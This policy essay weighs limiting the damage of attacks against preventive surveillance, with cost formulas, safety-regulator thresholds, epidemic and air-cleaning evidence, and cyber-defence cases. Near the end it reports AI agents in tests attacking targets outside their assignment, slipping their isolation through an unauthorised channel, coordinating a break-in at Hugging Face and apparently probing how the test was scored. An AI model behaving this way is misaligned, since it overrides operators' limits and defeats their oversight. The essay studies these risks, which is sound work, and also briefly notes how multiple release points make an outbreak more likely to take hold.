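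A developer that lets people download a model has much less control over it afterwards. Someone could remove the safeguards, run the model on a rented computer and use it to attack a hospital. The developer might be able to pay for the damage, but could do little by then to stop the attack. The user could have prevented it, but may have no money or may never be found. Making the developer liable would still influence its decision to release the model, but might also discourage harmless releases. Reliable records linking an AI system's actions to whoever was running it would make it easier to punish the user, although an attacker would have good reason to avoid keeping them.

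### What evidence would settle the question

To test this on careless companies, researchers would need to compare firms that do similar work but differ in wealth. If Shavell is right, poorer firms should take fewer precautions while the possible damage exceeds what they own, and the difference should shrink once a physical safeguard brings the damage below that level. Safety rules would have to stay the same throughout, or the regulator might have caused the change.

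Ransom attacks on hospitals could show how limiting damage affects offenders who want money. Some hospitals will install good backups earlier than others, so researchers could see whether extortion attempts decline at those hospitals and whether ordinary theft of patient data continues as before. They would have to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, because backups can make attacks fail without deterring anyone.

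The most useful evidence about people who want destruction would come from plots that police discovered early. Trial records and interviews might show whether the plotters knew about a city's defences, gave up a plan because of them, or moved to an easier target. Attacks meant to kill thousands are too rare for reliable statistics, so researchers would have to learn mostly from smaller ones. They could also test attribution by staging releases of a harmless microbe and recording how often investigators trace it to the right laboratory without hints.

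## How low must the harm ceiling be?

Writers who put limiting damage first say that society should be able to survive a single violation, but they don't say how much damage that allows. The cost of surveillance gives a rough answer. If watching everyone costs $1 trillion a year more than ordinary policing and prevents ten attacks, society pays $100 billion for each attack it avoids. Surveillance then costs more than it saves if existing defences keep the damage from each attack below $100 billion.

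### The break-even ceiling

Let C be the yearly cost of surveillance and s the number of violations that succeed in spite of it. Light enforcement costs c a year, and d violations succeed. If every successful violation does the full damage that the defences allow, H, the yearly totals are

surveillance: C + sH

light enforcement: c + dH.

Light enforcement costs less overall as long as

H < (C − c) / (d − s).

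The top of the fraction is what surveillance adds to the budget, and the bottom is the number of violations it prevents.

Some illustrative figures show how this works. Suppose surveillance costs $140 a year for each of eight billion people, Bostrom's price for an affordable Panopticon, so that C is $1.12 trillion. Ordinary enforcement costs $0.12 trillion. Ten violations a year succeed under light enforcement and none under surveillance. Then

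H < ($1.12 trillion − $0.12 trillion) / (10 − 0) = $100 billion.

If society values a life at $10 million, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. With a ceiling of $50 billion, light enforcement costs $0.62 trillion a year, including the damage, while surveillance costs $1.12 trillion. With a ceiling of $200 billion, light enforcement costs $2.12 trillion, so surveillance is cheaper.

The assumption that every attack does the maximum damage is cautious. If the average attack did only a tenth of that, the break-even ceiling would rise to $1 trillion. The assumption that surveillance stops all ten attacks is generous. If it stopped only eight, and each attack still did the maximum damage, the break-even ceiling would rise to $125 billion.

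Defences also cost money. Suppose light enforcement is safe only if society spends $300 billion a year on air filters and vaccines that a fully monitored world wouldn't need. Then c rises to $0.42 trillion, and the break-even ceiling falls to $70 billion.

The Panopticon's savings on ordinary crime would also lower the ceiling. If it saved $600 billion a year on police, courts and prisons, the ceiling would fall from $100 billion to $40 billion. If it saved more than $1 trillion a year, surveillance would be cheaper even if the violations did no damage, and liberty would be the only argument against it.

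### Adding liberty and the risk of tyranny

Suppose the world's eight billion people would pay an average of $500 a year each to avoid living under surveillance, or $4 trillion a year in total. Suppose also that surveillance adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a lasting world tyranny, and that such a tyranny would be as bad as losing $5,000 trillion, or more than 40 years of world output. The expected cost of that risk is another $5 trillion a year. The table shows how these costs change the break-even ceiling, and what happens if violations become a hundred times more frequent.

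| Costs of surveillance counted | Violations prevented each year | Break-even ceiling | Equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 10 | $100 billion | 10,000 |
| Money and liberty | 10 | $500 billion | 50,000 |
| Money, liberty and risk of tyranny | 10 | $1 trillion | 100,000 |
| Money | 1,000 | $1 billion | 100 |
| Money, liberty and risk of tyranny | 1,000 | $10 billion | 1,000 |

Someone who fears tyranny can therefore accept a much higher harm ceiling than someone who considers only monetary costs. But if a new tool makes attacks a hundred times more common, the ceiling has to be a hundred times lower, however much people value liberty.

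The harm from tyranny is the least certain number here. It should include only the extra risk that surveillance creates, because a terrible attack could also lead a frightened public to accept a dictator. If surveillance prevented more tyranny than it caused, this number would be negative and the break-even ceiling would fall.

The formula also compares only light enforcement and total surveillance. A government may do better with cheap, narrow controls in between, and these make total surveillance harder to justify. Suppose that screening DNA orders and a few similar controls cost $20 billion a year and cut successful violations from ten to three. They are worth adding to light enforcement if each violation does more than about $3 billion of damage. Total surveillance would prevent only three more violations for an extra $980 billion, so it would be worth adding only if each did more than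 about $327 billion of damage, over three times the original threshold of $100 billion.

### If the ceiling sometimes fails

So far the defences have always held. Suppose they keep the damage from a violation to $10 billion, well below the break-even ceiling of $100 billion, but that if they failed, 1.2 billion people would die, enough to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. At $10 million a life, the failure would cost $12,000 trillion.

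Let r be the chance that a violation breaks the ceiling, F the cost when it does, and B the break-even ceiling. The average damage from a violation is then (1 − r)H + rF. Light enforcement remains cheaper only if this average is below B, which means

r < (B − H) / (F − H).

With these figures,

r < ($100 billion − $10 billion) / ($12,000 trillion − $10 billion) ≈ 1 in 130,000.

On these figures, with ten violations a year, the $10 billion ceiling justifies light enforcement only if the defences fail no more than about once in 13,000 years.

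Lowering the ceiling hardly relaxes this requirement. Even if ordinary violations did no damage, the defences could fail only once in 120,000 violations. Counting liberty and the risk of tyranny relaxes it more, because B is then $1 trillion and the defences could fail once in about 12,000 violations.

Reliability can therefore matter more than the level of the ceiling. Suppose one city's defences allow $50 billion of damage but fail once in a million violations, while another's allow $1 billion but fail once in 10,000. Including the failures, the average violation costs $62 billion in the first city and about $1.2 trillion in the second. Halving the second city's ceiling would save $500 million per violation, while halving its failure rate would save about $600 billion.

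Surveillance needs to be just as reliable if it is the only protection. A world that relied on surveillance instead of defences would suffer as many catastrophes if surveillance missed one such attack every 13,000 years. The earlier assumption that surveillance prevents all violations hides this problem.

Nobody can establish such a low failure rate from experience alone. To be 95 per cent confident that a defence fails less than once in 130,000 attacks, an engineer would need to see about 400,000 independent attacks without a failure. She therefore has to rely on calculations, which can be wrong.

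Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists calculated a yield of six megatons, with a range of four to eight, because they assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute. The other form contributed even more energy, and the yield was 15 megatons. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the Manhattan Project's earlier one, which found that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

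Even a small chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose engineers calculate that their defences will fail once in a billion attacks, but there is one chance in 1,000 that they have overlooked something and the true rate is one in 100. The overall chance of failure is then about one in 100,000, which is already too high for the example above. Independent checks, or another defence that works in a different way, might reduce this risk, but more precise calculations of the known dangers wouldn't.

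### Why averages can mislead

An insurance company can rely on average losses because it expects good years to pay for bad ones, but a civilization that loses everything has no later years in which to make up the loss. Even at the break-even failure rate of about one in 130,000, ten violations a year would give a 0.75 per cent chance of losing 1.2 billion people within a century, and about a 7 per cent chance within a thousand years. Someone might reject that risk even though the two policies have equal average costs.

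The price of a life is also a poor guide to losses on this scale. Economists commonly infer it from how people trade money against small risks, for example when workers demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. At $10 million each, 1.2 billion lives would come to about a century of world output, which nobody could pay. That sum also leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity died out.

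*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), raises a similar objection to relying only on costs and benefits. Comparing them puts no upper limit on risk, but HSE believes society finds some dangers unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. A government that agrees could set a maximum yearly chance of devastation and compare costs only among the policies that stay within it.

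HSE also warns that strict limits can lead officials to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend far too much. A rule against any chance of ruin would be useless here, because light enforcement might lead to a pandemic and surveillance might lead to permanent tyranny. A limit has to apply to both dangers, and officials still have to estimate how likely each one is.

### The state must survive, and the losses must not pile up

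An attack can do relatively little financial damage and still make light enforcement impossible. Suppose hackers do $5 billion of damage, mostly by destroying the country's court files and police databases. The loss is far below the break-even ceiling, yet nobody can investigate the hackers properly or tell which prisoners should be in prison. The next offender then has much less reason to fear punishment.

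Punishment after the fact requires police, courts and evidence to survive the act. Whether they do depends on where the damage falls as well as how large it is. A virus that killed 500 people across a continent would leave most governments working normally. If it killed 500 people at the only laboratory that could trace viruses, the police might never find out who made it. Keeping copies of records in several places and training investigators in more than one city would help, although this may hardly change the total damage.

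A year's violations together must also be recoverable. Let R be the most that society can lose in a year and still rebuild. Then

d × H < R.

If the world could recover from losing at most $2 trillion in a year, and ten violations occurred that year, the ceiling could be no higher than $200 billion per violation. This is stricter than the $1 trillion ceiling from the break-even formula when it includes liberty and tyranny. Valuing liberty highly may justify accepting larger losses to avoid surveillance, but it does not make a society better able to recover from them.

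Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario shows why this condition is separate. After one bomb destroys a city, the police elsewhere can still look for the bomber, but hundreds of bombs would destroy civilization. If each bomb killed three million people, 400 would kill 1.2 billion, and only one in 20 of the undeterrable people in Bostrom's estimate would have to succeed in setting one off.

The harm ceiling must be low enough for society to survive a bad year. Attacks can cluster, because attackers copy each other and thousands of people may get the same new tool on the same day. If attacks were independent and averaged ten a year, more than 20 would occur in only about one year in 600, but clustering makes such years more likely. A society that expects as many as 50 attacks in a bad year, and can recover from $2 trillion of losses, needs a ceiling of $40 billion per attack. It must also be able to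 survive all 50 in one week, when hospitals and repair crews would have no time to recover between attacks.

Whether a loss is recoverable also depends on who suffers it. An attack that does $10 billion of damage costs the world less than 0.01 per cent of its yearly output, but it could destroy more than a small country produces in a year. Such a country would need help from abroad, and its courts might stop working long before the attack had a noticeable economic effect elsewhere.

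### Limits that regulators already use

Safety regulators have long had to decide how often an accident may kill many people at once. They use an *FN-curve*, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people against N. A harm ceiling would cut the curve off at the right, because no violation could kill more people than the ceiling allowed.

HSE's limit for a large industrial site, such as a chemical works next to a housing estate, is a one-in-5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. HSE based its criteria on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers judged to be only just tolerable after improvements. If a site exceeds the limit, HSE regards the risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the operator must reduce it or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. A site within the limit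 must still reduce its risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

The Dutch figures become stricter much faster as the number of deaths rises. A decree in the Dutch official gazette, Staatsblad, *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), set these yearly reference values for each site:

- 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 or more people
- 1 in 10 million for 100 or more
- 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more

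Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the reference frequency falls a hundredfold, whereas a regulator who cared only about average deaths would reduce it tenfold. Under the Dutch values, one accident that kills 1,000 people therefore counts as much worse than 100 accidents that kill ten each. Joining the values with a straight line on a logarithmic chart gives a figure of one in 2.5 million for 50 deaths, which is 500 times stricter than the British limit.

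But officials could approve a project that exceeded the Dutch reference values if they gave reasons, according to Omgevingsweb, a Dutch site on planning law. When they granted a permit or approved building nearby, they had to compare the risk with the values and explain their decision. They also had to consider how to limit a disaster and whether people could escape, and to let the regional fire service advise them. The decree set a firmer limit on the risk to each individual. A new site could not expose homes, schools or hospitals to a yearly risk of death above one in a million.

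Under the Netherlands' new planning law, officials no longer have to calculate an FN-curve, although they must still consider the chance that ten or more people will die, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet written before the law took effect. The law instead uses zones where a fire, explosion or poisonous cloud could kill people indoors. Officials use these zones to decide whether they need measures to limit the harm.

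Some local authorities still use the older method. South Holland's policy in the Provinciaal blad (2023) keeps a reference value for group risk, and a municipal rule in the Gemeenteblad (2026) provides for calculating it.

The new zones are closer to a harm ceiling, because they depend on how far the lethal effects of an accident could reach. But for decisions about new buildings, the law caps the poisonous-cloud zone at 1,500 metres, even if calculations show that the gas could kill people farther away. A permit application for the plant itself must still give the full distance.

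Recent AI laws also define a catastrophe by its size. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's legislature first set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries in its RAISE Act, but later amended the act to follow California's definition.

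Both laws require large developers to publish plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither law bans a model just because it could cause a catastrophe of this size. Unlike the British and Dutch criteria, the laws' definitions give no yearly frequency, so a company has to judge for itself when a risk is large enough to be "material".

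All these thresholds are far below the 10,000 deaths in the break-even example, and no regulator would approve a chemical plant that killed that many people ten times a year. The gap exists partly because a safety regulator considers a single site, while the example covers the whole world. Reducing the risk is also easier for a company, which can usually move a tank or build a wall, whereas the alternative in the example is to watch eight billion people.

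HSE's planning advice follows the same logic. It can be strict about new housing near a chemical plant because refusing permission costs much less than making an existing neighbourhood safer. It advises against most new housing where the yearly risk of death is above ten in a million, although its general limit for risks imposed on the public is ten times higher. Governments therefore do not accept the same number of deaths in every setting. Before adopting a safety regulator's threshold as its harm ceiling, a government has to ask whether preventing the harm would be as cheap as it is in the regulator's setting.

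### Fairness to the people who are harmed

The people who die in a tolerated attack did not agree to die so that others could keep their privacy. Surveillance might have saved them, and a net benefit to society is little comfort to their families. HSE recognises this concern when it describes an equity-based standard, which gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection.

HSE's limit for a risk imposed on the public for the wider good is a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year. In the basic example, ten attacks that each kill 10,000 people would cause 100,000 deaths a year, or one for every 80,000 people in the world. This is within the limit, though far above the one-in-a-million risk that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. If the ceiling rises to 100,000 deaths per attack because the government also counts liberty and tyranny, the yearly risk becomes one in 8,000.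 The policy would then satisfy the break-even formula but exceed HSE's limit for individuals.

Some people may also face much more risk than the average. If the attackers in the basic example chose only large cities with a combined population of one billion, people there would face a risk of one in 10,000, while farmers would face almost none. Within the cities, office workers might have filtered air while people in crowded housing did not. A fair ceiling would have to protect each of these groups, so a government might install filters in the housing first, even if protecting the offices would save more money.

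One reply is that society can compensate the victims. If the ceiling is $10 billion, ten attacks a year do at most $100 billion of damage, while light enforcement saves $1 trillion in the basic example. Taxpayers could cover all the damage and still be $900 billion better off. At the break-even ceiling of $100 billion, compensation would use up the entire saving.

The government would have to provide much of this money, since many offenders could not pay. Courts also tend to award too little. Van den Bergh and Visscher explain that damages often fail to cover pain, loss of life or uncertain future income because these losses are hard to value. A public fund could pay more generously, but it could not compensate the dead, so compensation answers the objection better for financial losses than for killings.

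Supporters of light enforcement can also cite road deaths, which number more than a million a year worldwide. Governments could prevent many of these deaths by limiting every car to 20 kilometres an hour, but they don't because people value getting around quickly. Like the victim of an attack, a child hit by a car on the pavement did not choose the risk.

The comparison has limits because most people who face danger on the roads also benefit from them, and road deaths usually happen a few at a time. People also care about why someone died. HSE reports that in the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from using gas in Britain was only about one in 1.5 million. The public was still concerned, particularly about landlords who put tenants in danger to avoid paying for simple safety checks. People may be even less willing to tolerate a deliberate attack, especially if the government could have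 prevented it cheaply.

Road deaths therefore show that a society may accept some fatal risks for the sake of freedom, but not that it should accept this one. HSE says people tolerate risks in return for benefits, and expect the authorities to assess those risks properly and keep them as low as reasonably practicable. A government that rejected surveillance and also failed to install affordable filters would not meet that expectation.

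Surveillance also burdens people who never agreed to it, including people wrongly accused because of it. So both policies make some people worse off for the benefit of others, and the state cannot avoid the fairness problem by choosing surveillance.

One way to compare them is to imagine people choosing between surveillance and light enforcement before they know whether they will be victims or suspects. In the basic example, surveillance costs each person an extra $125 a year and removes a one-in-80,000 chance of being killed. If a life is valued at $10 million, that protection is also worth $125, so anyone who values privacy at all would choose light enforcement. Someone who knew she lived in a likely target might choose differently, which is why a separate limit on the risk to each person is still necessary.

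### What would have to be measured

Anyone who wanted to set a real ceiling would need to replace these illustrative figures with estimates of several quantities:

- **The extra cost of surveillance.** Budgets can show the price of cameras, staff and defences. Surveys could ask what people would pay to avoid monitoring, or how much they would want in return for accepting it. The added risk of tyranny would have to come mainly from political history and judgement.
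- **The number of violations that surveillance prevents.** Police records show only some of the attempts, and monitoring may move offenders to another country instead of stopping them. Researchers would need to compare similar places with different levels of surveillance. They would also need to know how the number of attempts changes as the ceiling falls.
- **The damage from each successful violation.** Exercises and smaller attacks can show how much harm ordinary failures do. Researchers need the whole range of outcomes as well as the average, because the rare failures may account for most of the expected loss.
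- **The chance and cost of a ceiling failure.** Tests can reveal a defence that fails once in a hundred attacks, but not one that fails once in 130,000. For rarer failures, independent teams would have to look for mistakes in each other's calculations and report how often they find them.
- **The capacity to recover.** Governments would need to know how many attacks could happen close together, how much loss each region could bear, and whether its courts and police would keep working. They could practise running a criminal investigation after losing a city's laboratory, records and senior staff.
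- **The distribution of harm.** A record of who lives near likely targets, who has working defences and who receives compensation would show whether a low average hides a group that faces much greater danger.

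## Can the damage be limited for the dangers that matter most?

A wall can limit a chemical spill because the tank holds a known amount of liquid. But a virus multiplies, a computer attack can spread to other machines that run the same software, and an advanced AI system might find a way around its containment. People propose preventive surveillance mainly because of dangers like these last three.

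### Why the limit on an epidemic appears suddenly

The earlier outbreak example depended on keeping the number of people each patient infects, called the *reproduction number* or R, below one. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the average size of such an outbreak as

1 / (1 − R)

cases for each initial infection. If protection holds R at 0.9, an attacker who infects 100 people therefore causes about 1,000 cases.

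Above one, an outbreak that takes hold keeps growing until it runs short of people to infect. The share of the population that eventually catches the disease, A, is the solution of

A = 1 − e^(−R × A),

a standard formula that appears in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*. The table applies both formulas to 100 initial infections in a country of 50 million.

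| R | Total infections |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 8.8 million (18 per cent) |
| 1.5 | 29 million (58 per cent) |
| 3 | 47 million (94 per cent) |

Raising the average number of people each patient infects from 0.9 to 1.1 adds only one infection for every five patients, but it turns 1,000 cases into 8.8 million. The larger figures assume that people mix evenly, that nobody changes their behaviour and that no vaccine arrives. A real outbreak would probably be smaller, but the number of cases would still jump between 0.9 and 1.1.

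A government that aims for a reproduction number of 0.9 has little room for error. *Modeling Control Strategies of Respiratory Pathogens* reports 1,000 simulated outbreaks at each of 20 levels of infectiousness. Outbreak sizes varied much more as the disease approached the epidemic threshold, and the paper advises governments to aim well below it.

An attacker can also cause more cases without making the virus more infectious. With R at 0.9, the total number of cases is ten times the number of people he infects directly. If he releases the virus at 50 airports instead of one, and infects 100 people at each, he causes 50,000 cases instead of 1,000. Protection that holds R below one limits how far each infection spreads, but something else has to limit how many people he can expose at the start.

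When R is slightly above one, more release points also make an outbreak less likely to die out by luck. A new disease can disappear because the first few patients happen to infect nobody. For n initial cases, the chance of this is 1/Rⁿ. If R is 1.1, an outbreak that begins with one traveller has a 91 per cent chance of dying out. With ten initial cases the chance is 39 per cent, and with 100 it is less than one in 10,000. Natural outbreaks often start with one case, but an attacker can choose to start with 100. He can also choose a place where the disease spreads more easily, since a country with an average R of 0.9 may include a crowded city where R is 1.3.

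Even so, outbreaks that begin badly can remain small. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* reviews 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The first cases infected two others each in the median outbreak, and 38 in the worst. The median outbreak ended after four cases, the largest reached 134, and none killed more than 26 people. But doctors already knew the disease and had a vaccine, and an attacker with an engineered virus would try to deny them both advantages.

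### What happens when people clean the air

People who want to limit damage in advance put much of their hope in cleaner air. Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* that an engineered virus might spread before anyone felt ill, and that air cleaners that run all the time need no warning. Using these cleaners also doesn't reveal which viruses the authorities fear most. But the equipment would have to clean the air faster than it does for ordinary diseases, and people would have to maintain it for years when no epidemic was in sight.

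Laboratory results are encouraging. A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter captures at least 99.97 per cent of the particles that are hardest to trap. In one experiment that Lerner and colleagues describe, passing a room's worth of air through such a filter once removed 85 per cent of coronavirus particles, and seven times removed 99.97 per cent. Germicidal ultraviolet light kills microbes instead of trapping them. Some lamps shine only near the ceiling, while *far-UVC* lamps use a shorter wavelength and can shine on people within exposure limits. *Efficacy of an upper room ultraviolet-C (UV-C) technology versus far UV-C light* (Memic, Cadnum and Donskey, 2025) found that both kinds reduced an airborne test virus by similar amounts.

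The results in occupied buildings are much weaker. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned English care homes to receive portable HEPA filters in bedrooms and shared rooms or to carry on as usual. The main comparison covered 1,158 residents in the 91 homes that finished the trial. Residents of homes with filters had an average of 0.99 respiratory infections each winter, and residents of homes without them had 1.04. After adjustment the ratio was 0.92, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.33. The filters may have cut infections by about a third, had no effect or increased infections by about a third.

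The earlier outbreak example assumed that filters halve the number of people each patient infects. Hay and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of infections, and given their result, the machines they used probably don't have an effect that large.

The bedroom filters may have cleaned too little air. They ran on their quietest setting to keep the noise and draughts bearable, and cleaned 60 cubic metres an hour. In a bedroom of 36 cubic metres, that is fewer than two air changes an hour. Lerner and colleagues cite a tuberculosis outbreak at a university where better ventilation raised the rate to 14 or 15 air changes an hour, and infections among close contacts fell by 97 per cent. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, whereas care home residents may catch many of their infections by touch or at close range. Hay and colleagues had no air monitors, so they could not tell whether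 the air had stayed dirty or the infections had come by another route.

Smaller trials leave the same uncertainty. *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* compared periods with and without HEPA filters for 135 residents. Infections occurred in 25 per cent of residents with filters and 34 per cent without, a difference that chance could explain. *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* compared real purifiers with sham ones. The odds of high virus levels in classroom air were half as large with real purifiers, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.08 to 3.25, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

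Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, switched ultraviolet appliances on and off in matched shared areas of four Australian care homes over two years, with no appliances in the bedrooms. They counted 248 infections with the light off and 227 with it on, a ratio of 0.91 with an interval from 0.77 to 1.09. An analysis of the trend over the whole study, not originally planned, found 12.2 per cent fewer infections a week.

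A Danish study of far-UVC produced much more dramatic figures. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) report that hospital-treated infections were 88 per cent lower in a home with lamps in its common rooms, but only 31 per cent lower in a home that also had lamps in the bedrooms. The 31 per cent difference could be due to chance. If the lamps caused the reductions, the home with more of them should have done at least as well. Each treatment was tested in only one home, the homes were not assigned at random, and the researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the lamps. The researchers call the results preliminary. Better evidence may come from randomised trials of far-UVC, planned by Nix, Meeker and colleagues (2024) in *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, and of germicidal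 ultraviolet light in nursing homes, planned by Cornille, Luneau and colleagues (2026) in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*.

Suppose cleaner air reduces R by 10 per cent, roughly the effect that the two largest randomised trials suggest. That would end an outbreak of a virus with an R of 1.1, by lowering it to 0.99. But an R of 3 would fall only to 2.7, and the share of people who catch the virus would drop only from 94 to 92 per cent. The trials may understate what filters could do if every building had them, because staff and visitors could still catch a virus elsewhere and bring it into a home with filters. Even so, it would be unsafe to rely on air cleaning alone to stop a highly infectious virus.

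### Masks and vaccines

Several moderate defences can together do what none could do alone. Suppose that air cleaning removes 30 per cent of transmission, masks remove 40 per cent of what is left, and people who stay at home when ill remove 30 per cent of the remainder. A virus with an R of 3 then falls to

3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.88.

The evidence is better for close-fitting masks than for air filters, at least among people who wear them at work. *Mechanisms Matter* describes a trial in Beijing hospitals during the 2009–10 flu season, in which MacIntyre and colleagues (2013) assigned groups of health workers to different masks. One group wore ordinary surgical masks throughout the shift, and another wore N95 respirators, which filter better and seal against the face. MacIntyre and colleagues reported respiratory illness in 17 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second. But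 a trained, supervised nurse may wear a respirator more carefully than a bus passenger would.

Trials among the public are harder to interpret. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* discusses a trial in which people assigned to wear surgical masks reported fewer respiratory symptoms over 14 days. They knew they were wearing masks, so some may have felt protected and attributed a cough to something else. The benefit was largest among those who already believed masks work.

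Vaccines could bring R down later if they arrive in time. Scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but testing and approval took most of 2020. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine then prevented 95 per cent of cases in a trial with more than 40,000 volunteers. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, an optimistic essay about protective inventions, cites a plan by CEPI, an international vaccine fund, to have new vaccines ready within 100 days.

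Whether 100 days is fast enough depends on the other defences. If infections double every week, they multiply about 20,000-fold in that time, so an attack that infects 100 people grows to about two million infections. If masks and cleaner air stretch the doubling time to four weeks, infections multiply only 12-fold. Manufacturers would still need time to produce billions of doses.

### How a company limits a computer attack

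A malicious program that spreads by itself might disable all 20,000 computers on a company's network. If the company divides them into 40 separate networks with a few guarded connections, the program may disable only 500. Nightly backups, like the hospital's in the earlier example, also help if the company keeps a copy offline where an intruder cannot delete it. Transaction limits similarly reduce losses from theft. If no employee's login can send more than $1 million a day, and the bank notices fraud within two days, a thief with one login can take at most $2 million.

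These limits work only if the compartments fail separately. An attacker who corrupts a program that all 40 networks install can reach all 20,000 computers without crossing any of the guarded connections.

Attackers did this in June 2017 with NotPetya, a destructive program that the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes. Once inside a company, it spread using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for months earlier, but many companies had not installed the fix. It scrambled the contents of each computer and left no working way to recover them. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion worldwide.

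The NotPetya attack forced the shipping company Maersk to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports that Maersk had backups of most servers but none of the machines that control who may log in to the network. These machines copied one another's data, so the company had assumed that one could always replace another. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Maersk recovered thanks to this unplanned offline copy.

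On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a company that sells protection against hackers, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in just over an hour, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. The affected organisations had separate networks, owners and backups, but they all ran the same security program, which they had bought to limit damage.

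Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from this kind of accident. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. But an attacker who corrupted an update could defeat this precaution by programming it to do nothing until every customer had installed it.

Computer attacks may also come to threaten lives as much as money. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* warns that self-driving cars run on insecure operating systems, and that someone who took control of millions of them could drive them into crowds. Offline backups wouldn't protect people from such an attack, so the limit on damage would have to be built into the cars, for example through brakes that no remote command can override.

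### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that AI systems were improving at its hacking tasks faster than the earlier trend implied. In September it released test results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. An early version launched supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). Supply-chain attacks put malicious code into software that other people install, as NotPetya's creators did.

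AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking, and the targets were simulations, so the figures do not show how often the public version would do this. They are still relevant to the harm ceiling, because separating networks protects least against supply-chain attacks.

The case that AI favours defenders rests largely on argument and the precedent of automated flaw-finding tools, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* goes further and predicts that AI will make hacking prohibitively hard, partly by helping programmers prove mathematically that their code does what it should. The essay offers no measurements of its own to support this prediction.

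Both sides may be right about different victims. A software company can use AI to find and repair a flaw within a week. A hospital that runs an old scanner may wait a year for the same repair, and during that time AI makes the flaw easier for attackers to find. AISI's tests measure what AI can do in an attack. To learn whether attackers or defenders gain more, researchers would also have to measure how many flaws defenders repair with AI's help and how long the repairs take to reach places like hospitals.

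### When AI agents broke into Hugging Face

The limits on an AI system are similar to those on a dishonest employee. Its operators can restrict what it opens, how much money it spends and which computers it contacts, and they can switch it off. Such limits failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability.

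METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that OpenAI's attempt to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, so that a fault in one would not affect the rest, had failed. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack.

The damage was nevertheless limited, and much of what followed looked like light enforcement. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and moved to contain them. Investigators then reconstructed the events, and a US senator opened an inquiry.

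OpenAI also took preventive steps because it no longer trusted its safeguards. It paused part of its training of new models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. These steps were much narrower than watching the public, but they stopped work that had not yet harmed anyone, which a strict policy of waiting for harm and then punishing it would not have done.

The incident is weak evidence that the damage has a limit. METR concluded that the agents' attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, so an attack meant to cause as much damage as possible might have gone much further. OpenAI also took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible, which would be a long time if an AI system were copying itself to other computers.

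### How long defenders have before a model is free to download

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Developers may therefore be able to restrict access to a dangerous ability for only about that long.

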